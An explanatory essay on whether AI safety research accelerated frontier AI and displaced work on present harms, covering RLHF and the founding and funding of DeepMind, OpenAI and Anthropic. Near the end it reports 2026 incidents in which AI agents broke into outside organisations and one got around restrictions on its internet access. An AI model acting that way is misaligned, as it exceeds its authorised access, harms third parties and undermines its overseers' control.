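# Did AI safety research speed up AI development and draw attention from present harms?

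## Two claims about AI safety research and the terms needed to judge them

AI safety research is work meant to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it began among people who worried more about future systems that would be more capable than humans than about the software of their day. They also worried about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A large part of the field works on alignment, which means trying to make a system do what its developers or users intend. Some safety researchers joined or founded the companies that build general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and can be used for many tasks. The best known are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

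Critics make two claims against AI safety research. The acceleration claim is that it made powerful general-purpose models arrive sooner. The displacement claim is that attention to future catastrophe reduced the attention or resources given to present harms. Present harms are those from AI systems already in use: discrimination, wrongful decisions, exploitation of data workers, fraud, and sexual deepfakes.

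### Who presses the claims

The acceleration claim comes mostly from inside the field. Richard Ngo (2026), a former safety researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that people who described their work as alignment pushed OpenAI towards larger language models, developed the training method that made those models pleasant to talk to, carried the approach to DeepMind and then repeated it at Anthropic. Their stated plan was differential progress, which means advancing safety by more than capabilities (what AI systems are able to do), so that a system of a given ability would be safer than it otherwise would have been. Ngo thinks they achieved roughly the reverse, because arguments about marginal effects are so flexible that a researcher can find one for whatever he already wants to do. When he reread an old post that criticised the community's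 silence about AI companies, he found that he himself had voted it down, probably out of fear of alienating OpenAI.

Speeding up AI development is a fault only if the lost time would have been useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such time is useful in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities. Safety researchers learn by testing and using current systems, so if development runs twice as fast, they have half as long with each generation before its successor arrives. Fierce competition also pulls people away from safety and into capabilities research. In its strongest form, then, the acceleration claim is that the field reduced the time it said it needed.

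Researchers in AI ethics, the study of how AI systems affect people and societies, make the displacement claim. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls it the Distraction Argument: a focus on improbable but enormous risks diverts talent, funding and attention from harms that already fall on marginalised communities, and so delays fair treatment for them. Its best-known statement was a reply to an open letter. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on the site of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute.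 Their statement (DAIR, 2023) endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

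The displacement claim holds if money, expertise and political time are limited and are divided in a way that leaves out people whom AI systems are hurting now. It can be true even if an AI catastrophe is possible.

Gebru (2022) makes both claims in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, a WIRED article. It criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. She argues that the movement's wealthy donors funded a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety, and that their money shaped research priorities. Unlike Ngo's, her version of the acceleration claim doesn't depend on lost research time, because she locates the harm in the models themselves, which were released to the public with defects that she and her colleagues had already described.

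### How a chatbot is made

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model to better predict what comes next in vast amounts of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions like it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was such a model.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write examples of good answers, and developers train the model further on them. The task is still prediction, but the model now learns the manner of a helpful reply. Good examples take time to write, and for some hard tasks few people can write them.

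Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) requires less work from people. They compare answers that the chatbot has produced and mark the better one. A separate model learns from these judgements to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers that this model scores highly, using the scores as rewards. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) attributes the advantage of RLHF to the fact that, for complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write one.

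Safety researchers contributed to the first and last of these stages. They argued for larger pretraining runs and did much of the work of applying RLHF to language models.

### Two research communities

AI safety and AI ethics both took firm shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), but they had different origins. Safety drew on philosophical writing about superintelligence, above all by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked how people could keep control of a machine more intelligent than they are. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned such worries into an engineering agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism gave the work a moral argument and rich donors. The work's dependence on these donors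 became clear in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Advisers to FTX's charitable fund said they believed the fund could not honour most of its current grants, and Fortune (2022) listed safety research's loss of funding among the consequences.

Ethics researchers came from applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and began with harms they could document. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Ethics researchers tend to trace such harms to an old injustice that an institution has carried over into software, while safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective. Alongside the Distraction Argument, Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint against ethics researchers, the Scoping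 Argument, which holds that calls for justice or inclusivity give engineers too little to act on.

The fields also publish in different places. Ethics has had two dedicated conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018, while safety has no exclusive peer-reviewed conference and circulates much of its work as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,555 papers from both fields on how far they engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. Most papers in any field stick to their own problem, so the high rate of disengagement is weaker evidence of a divide than it may appear. Since so few papers were hostile, the quarrel seems to take place mainly in open letters, magazines and social media.

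Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship in 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and that 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. However, their classification relies on keywords, and it puts 51 per cent of the authors with two or more papers in a mixed category. Specialists in the two fields rarely write together, but many researchers have written about both.

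### The narrow and broad meanings of "AI safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, distinguish two meanings of "AI safety research." Under the Safety Conception, it includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or a lost war. Under the Catastrophic Conception, it deals only or mainly with catastrophe from future systems. The philosophers show that researchers often state the broad definition but work with the narrow one. They argue for the broad one on practical grounds, because the boundaries of a field affect whom governments consult and what gets funded.

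The published literature on AI safety looks broad. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers rather than human extinction. Its method favoured that result to some extent. It searched databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary reliability engineering, and it left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the websites where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing.

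InstructGPT shows how the choice of meaning affects both claims. It was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions, and its techniques went into ChatGPT. *AI Safety for Everyone* lists the InstructGPT paper among the influential contributions to safety. On the broad meaning of "AI safety", that is right, and the paper is one of the best examples supporting the acceleration claim. It also weakens the displacement claim, because part of the growth in "AI safety" is then work on the behaviour of current products. On a strictly narrow meaning, the paper is product engineering. The acceleration claim then loses this example, and the displacement claim becomes stronger because the remaining "AI safety" work has less to offer people whom AI systems harm today.

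A critic could therefore win both arguments by changing the definition of AI safety research halfway. Classifying work by its origin prevents this. RLHF for language models grew out of proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, made by researchers who were worried about such systems. It therefore counts as AI safety research, regardless of its later use in products. The two claims are mainly about work with that origin.

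### Four questions that people run together

The debate over whether safety research sped up AI development involves four questions: whether safety researchers took part in a development, whether their part mattered, whether others would have done the same soon anyway, and whether the result was bad on balance. People in this debate often answer one of these and treat the rest as settled.

For ChatGPT, participation is easy to show. Ngo names several researchers with alignment motives who worked on WebGPT, a browsing model that he calls ChatGPT's direct predecessor. He joined OpenAI in 2021 and remembers some of the arguments, but he relies on a former team member for how WebGPT led to ChatGPT. Whether the researchers' contribution mattered is disputed. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the early work on RLHF, thinks supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect,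 but Ngo finds this hard to believe.

What would have happened otherwise depends on whether we imagine history without one researcher, one company or the whole field. A colleague would probably have done a missing researcher's work, and a rival might have done a missing company's. Ngo argues that the most likely rivals also employed safety-minded researchers, who excused their own work by thinking that someone else would do it anyway. Each of them could be right that their own influence was small, even if the field as a whole made a large difference. But the field may also have made little difference, because cheaper computing would have let someone build large language models before long.

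Whether the outcome was bad is a separate question. In comments on the opening post of Ngo's series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one reader asked what the ratio of alignment to capabilities progress would have been with no public attempt at alignment research. Another expected many readers to think the world is better off with Anthropic in it, even with faster AI progress. Some have argued that earlier progress is safer because it uses up an overhang, a stock of idle computing power or known ideas that could otherwise let AI advance suddenly. Ngo rejects that argument, but he isn't confident that acceleration has been bad for the world. He is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't be trusted with great power.

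The displacement claim needs the same separation, because attention to one subject can grow without attention to another shrinking. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted papers at AI conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers about race rose from 17 to 69. Race-focused papers therefore fell substantially relative to safety papers, from half as many to about a twentieth as many. But their number quadrupled, and they stayed at 5 to 7 per cent of ethics research. The displacement claim has to be that work on racial harm would have grown faster if safety research had stayed small, and a count of papers can't show whether that is true.

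Whether safety research draws resources from present harms also depends on the kind of resource. A donor who would only ever have given to prevent extinction takes no money from an audit of hiring software, but a legislature with time for one AI bill may have to choose between the two concerns. Where money or attention did shift, calling the shift a loss requires a judgement about how likely and how grave an AI catastrophe is, and someone who expects disaster within ten years will see the same shift as overdue.

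### Chronology

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2015:** Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI, with the aim of building AGI that benefits humanity.
- **2016:** Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues publish an influential early paper on RLHF.
- **2020:** OpenAI releases GPT-3. In December Gebru leaves Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models; TIME records that she says Google fired her and that Google says she resigned.
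- **2021:** Former OpenAI staff, Amodei among them, found Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** FTX collapses, and on the 30th OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- **November 2023:** The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **February 2025:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
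- **2026:** Ngo publishes his retrospective on the alignment community.

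## Safety concerns in the founding and funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

People who feared advanced AI helped start all three companies behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, though their role was much larger at some than at others. At DeepMind, they provided a founder, an introduction and some of the early funding. At OpenAI, the founders gave this fear as one reason to start a new laboratory, and a charity worried about catastrophic risk later paid for a close partnership that included a board seat. At Anthropic, they made up the founding team and provided most of the first $704 million in funding.

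### DeepMind

Shane Legg was one of the few AI researchers of his generation who took both the prospect of AGI and its dangers seriously. According to TIME, he met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year, intending to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* singles out Legg's 2011 interview with the website LessWrong for its candour about risk. In the interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

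Legg described a chicken-and-egg problem with studying the dangers of AI before building it. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was, let alone how a human-level system would work, and he expected abstract analysis of the dangers to stay shaky until they had something concrete to study. People at OpenAI and Anthropic later made versions of this argument. Legg also saw a danger in raising the alarm, because by the time mainstream researchers started to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and begin an arms race.

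DeepMind's first significant funding came through the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans. The Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel funded the summit, which grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-profit, the Singularity Institute. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation and gave a lecture there as a pretext for a minute with Thiel. A *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, which summarises Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. At a party in Thiel's house, Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight. The founders came back the next day to pitch, and Thiel eventually invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in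 Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

The best-known person warning about AI made the introduction that led to DeepMind's first big investment. There is little sign that the warning itself persuaded Thiel to invest. According to 1843, he said at the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the new technology taking too long to arrive. *Book review*, a LessWrong post also about Mallaby's history, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he declined to invest further because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

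Other early investors in DeepMind were also worried about the dangers of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who became one of the main donors to research on existential risk, skipped the first round but invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Elon Musk also invested. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, he put in $5 million to watch what DeepMind was doing after Hassabis warned him that a colony on Mars would be no refuge from a hostile superintelligence, which Musk hadn't considered.

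These sums were small compared with the $650 million that Google paid for DeepMind in 2014, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. Google had competed with Musk and Mark Zuckerberg for the company. Facebook offered more, according to the LessWrong *Book review*, but Hassabis turned it down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk tried to stop the sale, but he may have helped bring it about, since he had boasted about his DeepMind stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder.

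Few people inside DeepMind were concerned about AGI. Richard Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that Legg had recently founded one team to work on AGI safety and another, more secretive team to work on building AGI. Some of Ngo's friends nicknamed the second the "danger team". Both teams struggled to recruit because so few of their colleagues took AGI seriously.

### OpenAI

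Fear of AI and fear of Google both motivated the founding of OpenAI, and its founders didn't always separate the two. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

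By this reasoning, people who believe AI is dangerous have a reason to build it, provided they also believe that it is inevitable and that their rivals are worse. Hassabis had similar fears but hoped to gather the best researchers in a single team, something like a Manhattan Project, which could go carefully because it had no competitors. In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. According to Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, the two listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. Both were among OpenAI's backers when it launched that December. Mallaby's account largely reflects Hassabis's side, and Musk had a grievance after the failed bid. Still, the safety meeting seems to have helped Musk and Hoffman start OpenAI.

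OpenAI's launch announcement named Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud business among backers who had together committed $1 billion. But OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its non-profit had raised under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

One of those donors was Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. If OpenAI's later fundraising totals include this money, the grant made up a little over a fifth of what the non-profit raised.

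According to Open Philanthropy's own account, *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. The foundation responded by proposing general support, although it noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art. It expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance work jointly with another director, and visit about once a week. He planned to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

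Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI because it wanted to be close to one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were improving the state of the art. It thought such organisations would be essential to making safety research respectable and giving safety researchers somewhere to work. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was also willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large effect. In its published case for the funding, however, Open Philanthropy did not weigh the possibility that the money would help bring transformative AI sooner, which would be the main drawback if the acceleration claim is right.

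Another weakness of the grant, which Open Philanthropy disclosed, was the foundation's close ties to OpenAI staff. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". These ties don't make the advisers' judgement wrong, and picking OpenAI as a future leader in 2017 was a good call, but the people best placed to ask whether the laboratory should exist at all either worked there or lived with people who did.

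In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society, because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Under the charter, OpenAI itself judges whether a project qualifies, and so far it has not stopped competing with any.

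Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within a week, and Toner left the board. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had mainly hoped to gain influence through the board, but directors with similar concerns failed when they tried to use the board's greatest power.

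### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's work on large language models, left at the end of 2020 with Daniela Amodei and other colleagues and founded Anthropic. He has since said that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. His was to build large models with more attention to safety.

Anthropic's early funding came largely from people who shared the concern about AI safety. In May 2021 it announced a first round of $124 million, led by Tallinn. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with long-term risks, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive. In April 2022 Anthropic announced a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX supplied about $500 million. Bankman-Fried was then effective altruism's most prominent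 donor after Moskovitz.

These were investments, and the investors could expect to profit. The administrators of FTX's bankruptcy sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Worry about AI and the hope of a return were both reasons to invest, so nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed. The money supported Anthropic for two years when it had almost nothing to sell, until the large technology firms invested. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion.

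Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round but was uneasy about the company. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that it was also proliferation, and that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

### Warnings as advertising

In February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside mainstream opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

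Altman had reason to enjoy the joke, since it credited Yudkowsky, one of the fiercest critics of OpenAI's work, with helping to make that work possible. The claim about DeepMind is accurate, at least regarding the introduction to Thiel. Altman knows firsthand what led him to help start OpenAI, and his writing from 2015 supports his account, although the book he recommended then was Bostrom's. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, because the field depended on cheap graphics chips and decades of work on neural networks.

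The remark reflects a wider idea that warnings about a dangerous technology attract ambitious people to it when they are meant to restrain them. On this view, someone who is told that a technology could end the world also learns that it is the most powerful technology in the world, and that a great deal depends on who gets it first.

Evidence about who funded these companies, and why, supports the idea that safety concerns motivated founders and early backers. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, not for the return. In his email, Altman argued for acting because AI was both dangerous and inevitable. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came from its budget for risks from advanced AI, so it wouldn't have considered the grant without that concern. Anthropic's founders and first investors are the clearest example of people motivated by safety.

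Safety concerns do not explain most of the large investments. Google wanted DeepMind's researchers, and Google's founders had long regarded AI as the company's future. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. In an email from that June, which came out in an antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his superiors that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. This was the worry any company has about a competitor. Amazon's deal with Anthropic gave Amazon a major customer for its data centres and chips.

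Even among the early backers, warnings are hard to separate from excitement. Most of the people who warned about AGI in 2010 also longed for it. Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superintelligence, and only later came to think that it would probably be lethal. The Singularity Summit brought together hopes and fears about AGI, and Hassabis went because Thiel would be there. If Yudkowsky had spoken only of the promise of superintelligence, Thiel might still have invested, but Musk might not have.

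Musk's quarrels make his motives harder to judge. *Book review*, on LessWrong, raises the possibility that his fear of a corporation controlling AI was really a fear of Google, since he later merged his own AI company into a giant conglomerate. Page had once told Musk that worrying about machines replacing humanity was "speciesist", and Musk reacted strongly. Mallaby judges Musk more harshly, saying he wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't build it himself. Musk's warnings appear to have been sincere while also serving a rivalry when OpenAI was founded.

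The warnings probably brought early money and talented people to a goal that most investors and academics thought was silly. Legg's 2011 fear came true in a form he hadn't described. The first people to panic were individuals who had heard the argument early and were rich or able enough to start a laboratory, rather than governments or established companies.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

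Anthropic is the hardest case for the view that AI safety research didn't speed up AI development, because its founders understood the danger of a race and said so. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it generally did not publish work on capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Amodei told the journalist Billy Perrigo in 2024 that he had feared setting off a race. He suspected that holding Claude back had been the right decision, but didn't think it was clear-cut.

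Anthropic showed real restraint in not releasing the working chatbot it had in the summer of 2022. This was expensive, because it could have had the market that ChatGPT took in November. Ngo criticizes Anthropic severely elsewhere in *What just happened?* but gives it credit for this decision.

Anthropic's restraint may have achieved little, or even backfired. The LessWrong *Book review* summarises Mallaby as saying that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped trigger the release just by having a chatbot, even though it was holding it back. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's entry into the field sped up AI development, but it depends on one historian's reading of OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI might have released ChatGPT a few months later anyway.

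Anthropic promised little in public about staying behind the frontier. It said that it did not "wish" to advance the rate of AI progress and aimed to be "thoughtful" about showing off new capabilities. People who spoke to Amodei privately understood the commitment to be stronger. Moskovitz and the essayist Gwern Branwen have both said they understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but would not release anything that meaningfully advanced the frontier. Neither has produced a written commitment, and they may have mistaken a description of current policy for a promise. If so, the misunderstanding was useful to Anthropic, which was raising money from people worried about AI, and the company did little in public to correct it.

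Anthropic soon gave its investors a different message. In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Anthropic predicted in the document that whichever companies trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks. The release ended the idea that Anthropic would follow rather than lead, however firm that idea had originally been.

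By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the two or three strongest AI developers in the world, and on some measures the strongest. In September, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month, the same as an older Claude model. Anthropic was also using its models to build their successors. It reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

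Anthropic also loosened its own safety rules. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pause training if they weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promise to pause therefore no longer applies in a close race, where it mattered most because a company has the most to lose by stopping and is most tempted to continue.

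### The defence, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's defence starts from the same premise as Altman's email, that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it. The company argues that it is therefore better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. It says these developers can study the most capable systems, set standards that customers and rivals come to expect, and speak to governments with authority because they know how the technology works. Amodei calls this a race to the top.

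Some evidence supports the defence. Three months after Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a similar framework, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. A non-profit could have written the same document, but it would have had no models to apply it to, and rivals would have found it easier to ignore. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy shows the weakness of standards that spread by example. Anthropic had set the example of promising to pause, and it set another by qualifying that promise. It did so for the same reason that had justified its founding, which was that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful.

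Critics reply that Anthropic is part of the competition it cites. Each strong new laboratory shortens the others' leads, so they all have more to lose by slowing down. In *What just happened?*, Ngo adds that Amodei did a great deal to bring about the race in language models while at OpenAI, and now runs Anthropic as a response to it. Ngo also finds it suspicious that the company has so many reasons for going fast. Its employees sometimes talk about promoting alignment, sometimes about beating OpenAI, and sometimes about beating China, so if one reason stops applying, another will usually remain.

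Some of this criticism is unfair. Amodei can't undo his work at OpenAI, and in 2020 he had to decide what to do next given that GPT-3 already existed. If the people who started Anthropic had stayed at OpenAI, the total effort going into larger models might have been similar for a while, with more of it under Altman. Anthropic added more to that total once it could attract billions of dollars and thousands of staff of its own.

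The first serious test of whether safety-minded frontier developers would stop came in summer and autumn 2026. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its account in *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned frontier training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

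In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

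This is the best evidence for the defence. Two of the world's leading developers gave up time worth a great deal of money, and one chief executive made a public commitment that another copied within days. Amodei's essay seems very unlikely to have had that effect if he had written it from a university.

Yet the pauses came after accidents, and no rule agreed in advance had required them. The companies had to stop because their own systems had broken into other people's computers, and any firm facing legal risk might have done the same. Anthropic paused some training environments while its other work continued. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing the pause, and Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI's pauses went further, which weakens the idea that Anthropic sets the standard. Not every company followed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that a general slowdown wasn't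 necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If the acceleration claim is right, these laboratories also brought dangerous systems forward by years, and a few weeks of partial restraint are small in comparison.

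## Safety arguments for training larger language models

Before they founded Anthropic, Amodei and his colleagues built OpenAI's largest language models, and they gave a safety reason for doing so. They argued that people express their values mostly in words, so a machine must be able to hold a conversation to learn those values from people. No machine could do this well in 2018, so they concluded that they had to build a much stronger language model before they could find out how to make one safe.

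### Why safety researchers wanted a stronger model

Around 2018, safety researchers at OpenAI were looking for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed one in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which made the better case. The judge may be unable to answer the question alone, but the researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Christiano's alternative was iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and passes these to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the combined answer, and repeat the process.

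Both methods need a system that can argue or answer in words. The three researchers had no such system, so they ran their main experiment on pictures of handwritten digits instead of arguments about subjects such as medicine or ethics. Two programs took turns revealing single pixels to a simple image classifier, which had to guess the digit.

Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model that people could give feedback on and that was "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". Hao quotes him in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of the company. Irving described the decision more plainly to Sebastian Mallaby, in a passage of *The Infinity Machine* that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?* He said the team struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions and then thought, "let's just make the language models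 stronger."

Amodei also gave Hao a more general reason. Nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for systems that weren't AGI but posed some of the same difficulties, hoping that handling these would prepare it for "the bigger leagues". Legg had made a similar argument in 2011.

The first steps of the argument have held up well. The systems that people now need to supervise are language models, and research on game-playing programs would have prepared them poorly for that. But the argument held up partly because the people who made it went on to build language models.

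The last step is weaker. Even if safety research needs a strong language model, it doesn't follow that safety researchers should build it themselves, or build it as early as possible. They could have waited for someone else's model, although they might not have had access to it. Irving had also helped find a way to make progress without a strong model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which he wrote with Amanda Askell, then also at OpenAI, proposed experiments in which people would play the parts of the debating machines. These could show whether a debate brings its judge closer to the truth, but not how a trained model would behave as a debater, which is presumably why Irving wanted the model as well.

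The argument also has no stopping point. Every model is too weak to show some problem that a stronger one will have, so a researcher who accepts the argument for GPT-2 can reuse it for each successor.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI released its first GPT in 2018. The model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and it had 117 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. Radford and his co-authors presented it as a way to improve performance on language tasks and made no argument about safety.

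Amodei saw that a larger version might give his team what it needed. According to Hao, Radford collected more text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models, ending with GPT-2 in February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. OpenAI held back the full version until November for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text.

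Hao reports that Amodei told colleagues OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but not release the result immediately. He argued that a lead over its competitors would give OpenAI time to work on safety. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

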